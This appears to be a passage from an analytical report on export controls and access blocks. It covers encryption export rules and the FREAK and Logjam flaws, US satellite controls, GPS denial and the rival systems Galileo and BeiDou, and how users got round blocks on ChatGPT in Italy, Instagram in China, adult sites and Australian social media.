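Critics of the controls relied heavily on counts of encryption products made outside the United States. Trusted Information Systems, an American security firm, started a count in 1993, and Hoffman and colleagues updated it. Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar tried to repeat the count in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016), long after the government had relaxed the controls.

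| Survey | Foreign products | Countries outside the US | How the researchers found products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Information Systems, to December 1997 | 656 | 29 | Continuous collection since April 1993 |
| Hoffman and colleagues, May 1999 | 805 | 35 | The earlier database, appeals to mailing lists, buyers' guides and web searches |
| Schneier and colleagues, February 2016 | 546 | 54 | Appeals to a blog and newsletter with over 250,000 readers, online lists, app stores and code repositories |

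Hoffman and colleagues found the 149 additional products in three weeks. At least 167 of the 805 products used algorithms stronger than DES, the 56-bit American standard. A campaign group, Americans for Computer Privacy, partly funded the work, and two of the five researchers worked for a security software company. These ties are a reason for caution about their judgement that foreign and American products were of similar quality. They are less of a concern for the count, because the researchers named the products they counted.

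Schneier and colleagues also found 319 American products, for a total of 865. The number of foreign products fell from 805 in the earlier survey to 546 in theirs, with very few appearing in both, but they describe their figures as lower bounds, so the fall doesn't show that the market shrank. They saw no difference in advertised strength between American and foreign products, though they judged quality mostly from marketing material. Some products could easily move to another country. When the anonymous developers of the disk-encryption program TrueCrypt stopped developing it in 2014, others continued it from France, Germany and Tanzania.

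Schneier and colleagues say the 1999 count showed that export restrictions "did nothing to reduce" the worldwide availability of encryption. A count of products cannot establish this, because a program with twelve users counts the same as one with twelve million, and some of the foreign products may have existed only because of the controls.

The National Research Council's committee examined brochures and manuals for foreign encryption products, which Trusted Information Systems had collected, and found that many of the products had serious flaws. One British program accepted a one-character key. The committee had no reason to think that American security products were better on average. But most people get encryption inside a browser, a word processor or an operating system rather than buying it separately, and very few foreign companies sold general-purpose software with encryption built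 in. A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA in January 1996 found none. Foreign programs could easily meet the quantity requirement in the formal test of foreign availability, because a single program can be copied for any number of users. Whether they were comparable to American products depended on whether the buyer wanted a separate security tool or an ordinary product with encryption built in.

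### Key escrow

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called key escrow. Americans would get strong encryption in a government-designed chip called Clipper, first for telephones and later for computers. Federal agencies would keep a copy of each key and give it to the police under a court order. Companies objected that foreigners would not buy a device whose keys the US government held. Civil liberties groups feared abuse. In 1997 a group of leading cryptographers reported that key escrow systems would be expensive and make everyone less secure.

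In 1996 the administration renamed its policy "key recovery" and proposed that private bodies hold the keys. As an incentive, it let companies export 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to develop products with key recovery, but each licence lasted only six months and renewal depended on progress. Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and RSA, formed an alliance to work on it, and more than fifty eventually joined. It is unclear how many of them were committed to key recovery, and some may have joined because it was an easy way to get an export licence. In September 1997 RSA's chief executive, Jim Bidzos, publicly compared the policy to giving the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives.

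The policy depended on other countries adopting it, and they did not. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to support key escrow in 1997, and the European Commission rejected it that October. The administration abandoned the policy at around the same time. Jarvis and Martin conclude that industry's argument about foreign sales was decisive. Most of their interviewees agreed, including Bruce McConnell, who had helped to lead the government's committee on encryption and said that its policy papers never treated the court cases as important. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, disagreed and thought the court rulings were the main cause. Eleven people's memories after more than twenty years can't settle the matter. Baker also recalled that nobody had looked closely at whether foreign customers would have refused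 the products, so industry's prediction may have influenced policy even if it was wrong.

### The end of most controls

The restrictions eased in steps. From the end of 1996, companies could export key-recovery products of any strength after a single review, as well as the 56-bit products covered by the two-year offer. In December 1998, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's looser successor, simplified their common controls on encryption. The administration announced a much broader relaxation in September 1999 and issued the new rules on 14 January 2000.

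The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes the controls that remained after the government had largely stopped trying to keep strong encryption from private buyers abroad. Companies had to submit products for review before selling them and report on their exports afterwards. The government could still review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern.

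### What the controls achieved

The argument that the controls partly worked rests on their effect on ordinary users. Governments that wanted secrecy could write their own encryption, and the National Research Council's committee acknowledged that major powers already did. But the committee also judged that the controls had noticeably slowed the use of encryption worldwide. American companies made more than half of global information technology sales, their exports had weak encryption or none, and foreign companies were not selling enough strong encryption to make up for it.

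Export controls also weakened encryption inside the United States, where the law set no limit, in large part because companies were reluctant to maintain two versions of a product. Writing a second version was fairly cheap, but marketing, manufacturing and supporting it were not. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module, and Americans who wanted stronger encryption had to install a stronger module themselves. Netscape sold a boxed browser with 128-bit encryption in the United States, but the version on the internet, which foreigners could download, had the weaker export encryption. Most Americans used the download because it was easier to get. The FBI said the controls may well have slowed the sale of encryption products in the United States.

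The size of the effect is hard to estimate. Few people used encryption in the 1990s even where they could get it freely, and the committee thought that both the controls and a lack of interest in security were responsible. Comparing the United States with other countries does not separate the two causes, because the controls affected products in both. The commercial cost is just as uncertain. The committee estimated that the affected market was worth at least a few hundred million dollars a year, but the highest plausible estimate was more than 100 times the lowest.

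### FREAK and Logjam

The weak versions, known as export-grade encryption, outlasted the rules by at least 15 years. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two computers first agree on an encryption method. Engineers designed the web's security protocols in the mid-1990s and included deliberately weak methods so that exportable software could use them. In these methods, the numbers used to set up a shared secret could have no more than 512 bits, a length that was weak by 2015. Such numbers need to be much longer than the keys described earlier, because an attacker can break them with mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every value.

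Most specialists thought the export-grade encryption left in some software no longer mattered. Matthew Green's *Attack of the week* (2015) gives their reasons: modern browsers and servers would choose a strong method, hardly any servers were believed to offer the weak ones, and breaking a new key for each connection was too much work. Then researchers in France and Spain and at Microsoft built a tool to test how security software handled unexpected messages, and used it to find the flaw called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a website could alter the browser's opening message so that it asked for export-grade encryption. The server replied with a 512-bit key, and because of programming errors some browsers accepted it although they had asked for a strong one. The attacker could then break the key and read or change the traffic.

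Researchers broke the export-grade key of the NSA's website for about $100, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015). Export-grade encryption was still common at the time. Censys' *The FREAK Attack* reports that 36.7 per cent of web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable on 3 March 2015. The share later fell to 6.5 per cent, but only from 9.6 to 8.5 per cent among the million most popular sites.

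*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) describes Logjam, a flaw in the protocol itself. It affected Diffie-Hellman, a technique in which two computers use a large prime number to agree on a secret. The server signed the prime but not the name of the method it had chosen, so an attacker could pass off a 512-bit export prime as part of a normal connection. After a week of preparation for one prime on thousands of processor cores, the researchers could break any connection that used it in about 70 seconds. About 8.4 per cent of popular secure sites were vulnerable, and 92 per cent of those used one of two primes, so two weeks' preparation covered nearly all of them. The main browsers responded by refusing short primes.

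The export rules are the reason the weak methods existed. In *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, Adrian (2016), one of the researchers who found Logjam, blames the rules for weakening the protocols badly enough to harm people using modern encryption. But the government relaxed the rules in 2000, and website operators and software developers left the old methods in place for the next 15 years, often to remain compatible with older systems. FREAK also depended on programming errors, and Logjam on a mistake in the protocol's design, neither of which the export rules required.

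## Satellite parts and satellite navigation: how allies reduced their dependence

In 1996 the United States moved both civilian encryption and commercial communications satellites from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's control. Encryption stayed there, but Congress had satellites put back on the Munitions List in March 1999. The change was aimed at China, but much of the adaptation took place in allied countries, where satellite makers began designing products without American parts. In the same years the European Union decided to build its own satellite navigation system rather than rely on the American one.

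### How one part brought a whole satellite under US rules

The change began after a Chinese Long March rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed, and engineers from the US manufacturers Loral and Hughes reviewed China's investigation of the accident. The Defense Department concluded that the engineers had very likely led the Chinese to the true cause, and that they had needed a licence to do so. Congress responded to this and similar breaches by returning satellites and all related equipment to the Munitions List, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007).

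The State Department licenses items on that list under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). According to the law firm Milbank's *ITAR Reform*, any foreign product that contained an ITAR-controlled part became subject to ITAR itself. The Commerce Department normally lets a foreign manufacturer re-export a product without a US licence if controlled American parts make up less than 25 per cent of its value. A $200 million European satellite could contain almost $50 million of these parts under Commerce's rule, but a single specially designed connector controlled under ITAR meant that the manufacturer needed American permission to re-export it. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) found that no other country controlled the re-export of foreign satellites in this way.

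Officials rarely refused that permission to allies. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licence applications for satellite parts going to 36 partner countries, approved 95.7 per cent without conditions, and denied or returned about six. The problem for buyers was delay and uncertainty. A satellite operator's American supplier needed approval to discuss technical performance, arrange insurance (mostly in London), ship the satellite to the launch site and help ground staff fly it. By 2006, approval of an agreement to provide technical help took more than three months on average.

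### Designing out American parts

In the early 2000s the French company Alcatel announced an "ITAR-free" satellite, with no parts under ITAR control. Its space business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, a French-Italian manufacturer, which sold the design as a version of its Spacebus 4000. Customers avoided the American licensing process and could launch on Chinese rockets, which US rules prohibited for satellites with American parts. The design therefore protected its maker against losing American supplies and gave it access to business that American competitors could not take.

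European agencies helped replace individual parts. The European Space Agency reportedly spent a year studying ITAR's effects, and engineers then redesigned a star tracker, which works out a satellite's orientation from the stars, to use French components instead of American ones. James Lewis, in an opinion piece for CEPA, a Washington think tank, says that European Union subsidies created component makers to replace US suppliers and that some smaller American firms left the business.

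American suppliers described the same process in a survey for the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014). One said that European customers asked local firms to design equivalents of its products, and those firms then competed with it in the United States as well. Such losses are hard to reverse because the new supplier has already paid its development costs and can spread them over more customers. Some firms also gave up sales the rules may have allowed. One turned down a Canadian order for magnets for satellites because it could not be sure whether they were controlled.

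### How much market share did the rules cost?

The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* reports that the US share of commercial satellite manufacturing fell from an average of 83 per cent before 1999 to 50 per cent afterwards. The Air Force Research Laboratory measured the share in three ways and found declines of very different sizes.

| US share of the world market | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
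|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite manufacturing revenue, including government satellites | 63% (1996–1998) | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched, all orbits | 84% (1994–1998) | 79% | 65% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched, geosynchronous orbit only | 72% (1994–1998) | 66% | 62% |

The fairest comparison of the US share before and after 1999 uses only satellites in geosynchronous orbit, which circle the Earth once a day and so stay roughly above the same place. In the late 1990s American firms built large fleets of small satellites for the low-orbit telephone networks Iridium and Globalstar, which inflated the US share before 1999 and made the later decline look steeper.

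Even the geosynchronous figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. Customers usually order a satellite two or three years before launch, so many of those launched between 1999 and 2001 were ordered before the rules changed. Yet six of the ten percentage points had been lost by the end of 2001. The decline also had other causes. Demand for communications satellites fell in the telecommunications slump, European buyers preferred European products, and some satellite operators were partly owned by governments that had their own manufacturers to support.

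Individual orders are better evidence that the rules mattered. The Space Review reports that in 2003 the operator Arabsat bought two satellites from the European company Astrium instead of its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared that licensing would delay delivery. Telesat Canada also turned to Astrium. Chinese operators bought no satellites subject to US export rules after 1999, ordering at least six from European and Israeli suppliers. China also developed its own satellite design, which it sold to Nigeria and Venezuela.

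US companies told an Air Force Research Laboratory survey that ITAR had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, equal to about 17 per cent of what they did sell abroad. In a later Bureau of Industry and Security survey, companies put their losses from all export controls at between $988 million and $2 billion for 2009 to 2012. Both sets of figures come from companies that wanted looser rules, and no one can check what customers would otherwise have bought. Smaller suppliers suffered most, but the industry as a whole was healthy because foreign customers provided no more than about a tenth of its revenue.

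Young (2009), who co-chaired a study group on the subject at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Congress that foreign space industries would have grown anyway but that US controls had sped up their growth. The evidence supports this better than the claim that the controls created those industries. The Departments of Defense and State reported that when foreign manufacturers stopped buying American parts, US officials also lost information about what those manufacturers were building and for whom.

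### The American chips in the ITAR-free satellite

Thales Alenia's satellite still contained some American parts, which their makers had described as ordinary commercial or dual-use goods. The State Department spent several years investigating whether ITAR covered them. For much of that time, the company accused the department of adding trivial components to the Munitions List to block satellite sales to China. In August 2013 the company reversed its position, saying that American suppliers had been misclassifying parts since about 2000, SpaceNews reported. It also said that the department had cleared it of any violation and had blamed those suppliers.

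One of the suppliers was Aeroflex, a New York company that made chips able to withstand radiation in space. From 2001 to 2003 it shipped 100 chips customised for the Spacebus 4000 to France, and the chips were later launched from China. The State Department alleged 158 violations across the company's business. Aeroflex agreed to an $8 million fine, half of it suspended because of what it had already spent on improving compliance, according to SpaceNews. Thales Alenia discontinued the ITAR-free line.

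So a product customers had believed was a European substitute had depended partly on re-exports that the US government considered illegal. Europe's share of the market for finished satellites had grown, but one of its main manufacturers still needed a few specialised American chips, and the State Department could restrict their supply through the American company that made them.

### The reform of 2013 and 2014

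In 2012 the Departments of Defense and State told Congress that ordinary communications satellites and less capable imaging satellites no longer belonged on the Munitions List. They argued that comparable products were available from other countries, so stricter American rules gave no security benefit. Congress restored the President's power to move satellites off the list in early 2013. The U.S. Department of State (2014) published its narrower list in May 2014, and control over exports of most commercial satellites and their parts returned to the Commerce Department. The new rules took effect sooner for radiation-hardened chips, the type that Aeroflex had sold.

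The change removed most of the burden that had encouraged allies to look elsewhere, but kept the strict rule for China, its target. The two departments' plan let many parts go to 36 friendly countries without individual licences and restored the 25 per cent rule for most destinations. Some parts that stayed on the Munitions List also no longer brought the whole satellite under ITAR, according to slides by Kevin Wolf, then a senior Commerce Department official. But a European satellite with a single specially designed American connector would still need a US licence to go to China, and officials would normally refuse it.

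### Degrading and denying GPS

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a network of American military satellites that anyone can use without charge. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time. A receiver calculates its distance from a satellite by measuring how long the signal took to arrive, and needs four satellites to fix its position and correct its own clock. The signal travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a timing error of 330 billionths of a second makes the measured distance wrong by about 100 metres.

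Until May 2000 the United States deliberately introduced errors into the civilian GPS signal, a practice called Selective Availability. Civilian users could typically find their position to within about 100 metres, while the US military had the accurate signal. Users could correct much of the error with differential GPS, in which a ground station at a known location measures the error in the satellite signals and broadcasts corrections. The US Coast Guard ran a network of these stations, which helped sailors correct errors that the government itself had introduced.

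President Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, announced on 1 May that the United States would stop degrading the civilian signal. Existing receivers became up to ten times more accurate overnight. But the United States kept the ability to deny GPS in a particular area. According to *Selective Availability*, a government account, the old method could only affect the whole world at once, and the military was developing ways to block the signal regionally. In 2003, around the start of the Iraq war, the government repeated that it could prevent hostile use in a theatre of operations without disrupting civilian use elsewhere.

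### Galileo

The European Commission's *Galileo* (1999) proposed a European navigation system in February of that year, while the United States was still degrading the GPS signal. The Commission argued that without its own system, Europe would not control a technology on which the safety of its transport depended. The United States might also begin to charge for GPS, and Europe could not develop an alternative quickly if it did. European companies would be at a disadvantage in a market that the Commission expected to reach €40 billion by 2005. The Commission added that GPS worked poorly in cities and in the far north, and that a second system would fill gaps and serve as a backup.

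The Commission estimated that Galileo would cost €2.2 billion to €2.9 billion to build and €140 million to €205 million a year to run. Under the cost model's hedging calculation, a 5 per cent chance of losing GPS would justify the building cost only if the loss would do at least €44 billion to €58 billion of damage. The 5 per cent is invented, but the calculation shows why the Commission also needed the industrial and transport benefits to make the case for Galileo. But those benefits alone were not enough to attract private builders. The Commission acknowledged that public money was essential as long as GPS was free, and considered a levy on receivers to help pay for Galileo.

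A jointly developed system would probably have been cheaper, and the Commission had explored one. It wanted guarantees against disruption, a full share of control and a chance for European firms to compete for all the work. The United States refused to share control of GPS, mainly for military reasons. Europe went ahead even after Clinton's announcement. Restoring the full signal had removed a daily inconvenience, but the United States still controlled the system. CORDIS's *Galileo project set to continue* records that in late 2000 the Commission still called a separate European constellation a condition of independence. Galileo began its first services in December 2016, almost 18 years after the proposal. Europe had guarded against a loss of access that it had never suffered. By contrast, Woodward and Rogoyski describe how allied users of two Anthropic models lost access without warning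 in June 2026.

### BeiDou and GLONASS

A popular account traces BeiDou, China's navigation system, to the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996. China fired three missiles into the sea near Taiwan and lost track of two, and Chinese officers suspected that the United States had interfered with GPS. According to Chan's *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*, a retired senior officer called the episode an "unforgettable humiliation" that led China to build its own system. Andrews describes the incident only as alleged, and no public evidence establishes why China lost track of the missiles.

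The project began before 1996. Chinese engineers were working on a navigation system called Lighthouse 1 in 1970, eight years before the first GPS satellite flew, but the authorities closed it in 1980 for lack of money and technology, China Daily reports. The scientist Chen Fangyun and his colleagues proposed BeiDou in 1983. The government approved it in early 1994 to reduce China's heavy reliance on foreign networks, according to Zhao's *Navigation system's historical timeline* (2020). The EurAsian Times' *“Breathing Fire” After Yinhe Embarrassment, China’s Pledge To Counter U.S. GPS* points to an alleged incident in 1993, in which the United States blocked GPS for a Chinese ship. That was before the approval but ten years after the proposal.

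China built the system in three stages, set out in the State Council Information Office's *China's BeiDou Navigation Satellite System* (2016).

| Stage | Started | Service | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeiDou-1 | 1994 | 2000 | China |
| BeiDou-2 | 2004 | 2012 | Asia-Pacific |
| Global system | 2009 | Planned for about 2020 | Worldwide |

The first stage needed only two satellites, because it combined the two measured distances with the known size of the Earth. But users had to transmit a signal to find their position, which is a serious drawback for soldiers trying to stay hidden. BeiDou-2 also let users find their position just by receiving signals. If the 1996 episode influenced the project, it more plausibly influenced this expansion than the original decision. Chan reports that China spent billions of yuan on BeiDou-2 over about a decade.

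Russia's GLONASS is even less connected to American denial. The Soviet Union launched the first GLONASS satellite in 1982 as part of its own military system. The network shrank in the 1990s for lack of money, and in 1999 Russia offered Europe what the Commission described as effectively a full partnership in a new civil system based on GLONASS. The offer suggests that Russia needed a partner to share the work and that keeping foreigners out was not its priority at the time. Russia restored the network to full strength by 2011.

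### Did the possibility of denial cause the rival systems?

Every country outside the United States could lose access to GPS, but very few built a global alternative, so that risk cannot have been enough by itself. A government also needed rockets, a space industry and billions to spend, and it usually expected other benefits. China's official aims included national security, new industries and a "world-class" system, so military need, industrial policy and prestige all played a part.

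Europe probably would not have built its own satellite navigation system without the fear of dependence, because GPS was free and the commercial case alone had not persuaded private investors to build a competitor. China had a stronger military reason, since its forces could hardly plan to fight near Taiwan with a navigation signal that the US military controlled. The possibility that the United States could cut off access was enough to motivate both, without proof that it had ever done so to anyone.

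In September 2007 the United States tried to make its restraint permanent by deciding to buy the next generation of GPS satellites without the equipment for Selective Availability, so that no later president could simply switch the feature back on. The model by Clayton and colleagues supports this kind of advance commitment. But the decision did not cover regional denial, and it came more than eight years after the Galileo proposal and three years after China had started BeiDou-2.

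## Blocked websites and apps: how many users find a way around

A person who loses access to a website can often get it back the same day for a few dollars a month, whereas Europe and China spent many years and billions reducing their dependence on GPS. The usual tool is a virtual private network (VPN), which sends the user's traffic through a computer somewhere else, so that it appears to come from that computer's location instead of the user's. Authorities rarely punish people for this, so the cost model predicts wide use of VPNs, as it did for PGP. In practice, the share of users who get round a block has ranged from a few per cent to more than half.

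### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced a block on ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. The block began the next day and lasted until late April, by which time OpenAI had responded to the authority's concerns. ChatGPT was already unavailable in China, Russia and several other countries, but Italians had been using it freely. Many programmers store their work on GitHub, a website that records the time of every change, so economists could see day by day what happened when Italian programmers lost ChatGPT.

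Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared 1,786 GitHub users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France, where ChatGPT stayed available. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in Austria and France from the change in Italy over the same days. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all three countries equally. It assumes that without the block, Italian users would have followed the same trend as the others.

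The main measure was whether a user published a release, a version of a program ready for other people to download. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, about 2.4 per cent did so on a given day. Between the Monday and Tuesday before the block and the Monday and Tuesday after it, this share rose by 0.2 percentage points in Austria and France but fell by about 1 point in Italy. The estimated effect of the block was therefore a fall of 1.2 points, half of the 2.4 per cent. Over the next three working days, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

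Kreitmeir and Raschky summarised this as a 50 per cent fall in the output of Italian developers, which is more than their data show. Releases are rare, and broader measures of activity on GitHub showed no significant change. Nor did any measure for users who listed no organisation. The data on releases are consistent with a fall of anywhere from about a tenth to nine-tenths.

The researchers suspected that programmers had lost two days looking for a way round the block. To check, they used a synthetic control, which combined data from many countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the block. This method is useful when one country changes its policy and no single neighbour is a good match for it. They treated the difference between the estimate and the real data as the effect of the block. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs in Italy were 52 points higher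 than expected. Google scores searches relative to the busiest day in the period, which it sets at 100, so the figure is not the percentage of Italians who looked for a VPN. The increase faded over the next three days.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at Tor, a free network that hides a user's location by passing encrypted traffic through several volunteers' computers. Ordinary Tor use hardly changed, but the number of people connecting through bridges, which are unlisted entry points, rose by nearly 10 per cent. They suggest that bridges made ChatGPT less likely to block users. This is doubtful because a bridge hides only the point where traffic enters Tor, and the point where it leaves is still visible to the website. Bridges would have been more useful to people whose employers blocked Tor on the office network.

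### The revised result

A year later the same researchers replaced their paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They added Spain to the comparison countries, more than quadrupled the sample and separated experienced users, who had opened their GitHub accounts before 2017, from less experienced ones.

| | 2023 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 8,193 | 36,374 |
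| Main measure | Chance of publishing a release on a given day | Chance of any recorded output on a given day, such as saving new code |
| Effect over the first two working days | Down 1.2 points from 2.4%, for users who listed an organisation | Less experienced users: up 2.4 points from about 24%. Experienced users: no significant change |

Less experienced programmers were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something on a given day after they lost ChatGPT. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before. Over four working days, however, they were roughly a fifth less likely to close a reported problem, perhaps because they had been using ChatGPT to find bugs. Kreitmeir and Raschky think the chatbot often gave less experienced programmers faulty code that took a long time to fix. They acknowledge it may simply have been a distraction, and their data cannot separate the two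 explanations.

Releases still fall in the larger sample, but by only 0.17 points, about a seventh of the original estimate, and the fall is not statistically significant. The two estimates are not strictly comparable because the larger sample includes users who listed no organisation. The new estimate confirms at most the direction of the earlier result, though Kreitmeir and Raschky say it confirms the result itself. The claim that the block halved Italian programmers' output should be dropped. Without that claim, there is also little reason to think that they lost two days' work finding a way round the block.

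The results for VPN searches and Tor are the same in both versions. They show that some Italians reacted within one working day, but not how many regained access to ChatGPT, because the researchers had no daily figures on VPN use. Many employers prohibit VPNs and Tor on their networks, so some people could probably reach ChatGPT at home but not at work.

### Instagram in China, and an offer of free access

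China blocks many foreign websites with a filtering system called the Great Firewall. About 3 per cent of the country's internet users regularly paid for a tool to get past it, according to a figure cited in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018). On 29 September 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong, the government suddenly blocked Instagram, a popular photo-sharing app.

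In a sample of 419,279 Instagram posts tagged with locations in mainland China, the average number of people posting each day fell from 6,368 before China blocked the app to 3,376 afterwards, or 53 per cent of the earlier figure. Those still posting needed a VPN or similar tool. People who tag their location are a small minority and may be keener than other users, so the true share who got around the block was perhaps lower. Most of those who stayed had probably not used a VPN before. One app, VPN Express, rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth place in China's iPhone download rankings.

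People who use a VPN to reach Instagram can also use it to reach every other blocked site. On the day China blocked Instagram, about six times as many people as usual opened Twitter accounts from the mainland, although Twitter had been blocked there since 2009. Blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages, all on political subjects, received about 160,000 extra views, though the data don't show which countries these came from. Few of the new Twitter users seem to have come for politics, since nearly 80 per cent of the accounts they first followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes. But by their second day they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users. The block reduced Instagram use but weakened the government's blocks on several other sites. The government made VPNs harder to use over the following months, but nobody has shown that this was a response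 to the Instagram users.

Chen and Yang tested the opposite case, giving people access they had never had. In late 2015 they recruited 1,807 students at two universities in Beijing. They set aside 331 who already used a tool to get past the firewall, and gave 963 of the rest a free 18-month subscription to a good one, worth $25 a month. Setting it up took less than a minute, but only 55 per cent of those who received the subscription without further encouragement activated it. When students were offered a free video-streaming account in the same way, 86 per cent activated it within a week, so the lower figure was not simply due to students overlooking the message.

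Students in this group who kept using the tool spent about 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, especially Google and YouTube, but fewer than 5 per cent of them regularly read foreign news. The researchers also encouraged 650 of the 963 students to read foreign news. Newsletters describing foreign news sites had no visible effect on what students read. The researchers then ran four quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer, which students could find on the front page of the Chinese edition of The New York Times. Average reading time among those who had activated the tool rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, and much of the increase lasted after the quizzes ended. The encouraged students were also 14 percentage points more likely to activate the tool, and 23 per cent of them paid to keep it at the end of the study.

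Chen and Yang conclude that students had underestimated the value of uncensored news. Fear is a less likely explanation, since $2.50 would hardly persuade a frightened student to visit a banned newspaper. The students were young and mostly from an elite university, so the percentages may not apply to China as a whole, but the contrast with Instagram's users is large. Nearly half of the students did not activate a free tool that would have given them Instagram, Google and the foreign press, whereas roughly half of Instagram's daily users got past the firewall to keep an app they already enjoyed.

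### Age checks on adult websites

Since 2023, twenty-five US states have required pornographic websites to check that visitors are adults, usually by asking for an identity document. Pornhub, the largest site, responded by blocking everyone in most of those states. Its two biggest competitors, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws. Users could turn on a VPN, switch to a site that was still open, or stop watching.

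VPN companies often report large percentage increases in sign-ups after a block like this. They profit if people believe that everyone is buying a VPN, and a percentage increase means little without the starting number. If a company normally gains 100 customers a day in a state, an increase of 1,000 per cent is another 1,000 customers a day, in a state that may have several million people. A sign-up also doesn't show that the customer visited the blocked site.

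Data from Google searches do not depend on the VPN companies. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) found that three months after the laws took effect, searches for the main site that complied were down 51 per cent. Searches for a large site that did not comply were up 48.1 per cent, and searches for VPNs were up 23.6 per cent. The Phoenix Center, a think tank, found that VPN searches jumped 47 per cent in the first week and stayed above normal for about 20 weeks. But someone who has found a VPN doesn't need to search for one again, so a fall in searches does not show that fewer people are using VPNs. Google also uses the internet connection to estimate a searcher's location, so a person in Texas using a VPN may appear to be in another state.

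*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) avoids this problem by using browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 Americans who had agreed to let a research company track their devices. The company knew where each household was, even if someone there used a VPN. The paper compares states where Pornhub had shut off access with states where it had not, and breaks down what happened to every 100 hours that people had previously spent on the 25 largest adult sites.

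| What happened to the time | Hours |
|---|---|
| Already on sites that ignored the laws | 50 |
| Continued on restricted sites, apparently through VPNs | 30 |
| Moved from restricted sites to sites that ignored the laws | 10 |
| Stopped | 10 |

Users therefore still spent about three-fifths as much time on the restricted sites as before. This held for the eight weeks that the researchers followed. These figures are shares of hours, not of people, so a minority of heavy users could account for much of the continued use.

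Brown and colleagues inferred VPN use from time spent on sites that should have been inaccessible. Some of that time may have come from people who passed an age check on a smaller site or only saw Pornhub's notice about the block, though the researchers expect both to be minor. The panel also missed private browsing and consisted mostly of desktop computers, although most people visit these sites on their phones.

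More seriously, the panel contained only adults, while the laws were meant to protect children. Indirect evidence about children is mixed. People aged 18 to 24 reduced their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, and teenagers may behave like the younger group. But viewing on desktop computers fell more in homes with children than in homes without.

### Australia's ban on social media for under-16s

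In December 2025 Australia became the first country to ban children under 16 from having accounts on major social media platforms. The law covers ten platforms and allows fines of up to A$49.5 million against them, according to ECONtribute (2026), but sets no penalty for the children. A child can get around the ban by giving a false birth date, borrowing a parent's or older sibling's account, or using a VPN.

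Three surveys from the first months all found that most children were still on the platforms.

| Survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, March and April 2026 | 507 Australians aged 14–18 | About 27% of banned 14- and 15-year-olds complied |
| Molly Rose Foundation, March 2026 | 1,050 Australians aged 12–15 | Over 60% of those who had accounts before the ban could still use at least one |
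| Study in The BMJ, three months after the ban | 408 people aged 12–17 in New South Wales | Over 85% of under-16s still used platforms covered by the law |

The figures for the first survey come from the Becker Friedman Institute, those for the second from Fortune (2026), and those for the third from Boing Boing's *Australia's social media ban not working, study finds*. The percentages differ partly because the surveys asked different questions of different age groups. All three rely on what teenagers said about themselves.

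About two-thirds of the young users in the Molly Rose Foundation's survey said the platforms had taken no action over their existing accounts, so much of this use was not circumvention. The foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, campaigns on online safety and has an interest in exposing platforms that do too little. Even so, high use in the first months is probably better evidence of weak enforcement than of children's technical skill.

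Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* that compliance had fallen further, to about 5 per cent, two months after their first survey. Teenagers said they would want about two in three of their peers to comply before they did, and they saw those who complied as less popular. A ban that removes only a few of a teenager's friends from a platform therefore gives the others little reason to leave.

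### Who gets round a block

Habit is the best-supported predictor of whether people get around a block. The people who stayed on Instagram after China blocked it had received more likes and comments before the block than those who left, so they had more to lose. The students in Beijing had no habit of reading foreign news until they developed one through the quizzes.

Skill and money matter more when the motive is weak. In Chen and Yang's study, 22 per cent of students at the elite university already used a tool to get past the firewall, compared with 3.4 per cent at the lower-ranked one, and these users came from richer and better-connected families. Many more ordinary people learned to use a VPN when the Instagram block gave them a reason to. Before the block, people who used Twitter from mainland China were concentrated in large cities, and only 39 per cent had set the site to Chinese,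 compared with 80 per cent of those who joined on the day of the block.

A sudden block gives many people a reason to look for a way around it on the same day, when they may be in the middle of a conversation or a piece of work. A crisis can also give people a reason to get around an existing block. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* that the pandemic led more people to get past the firewall because the crisis made them want news.

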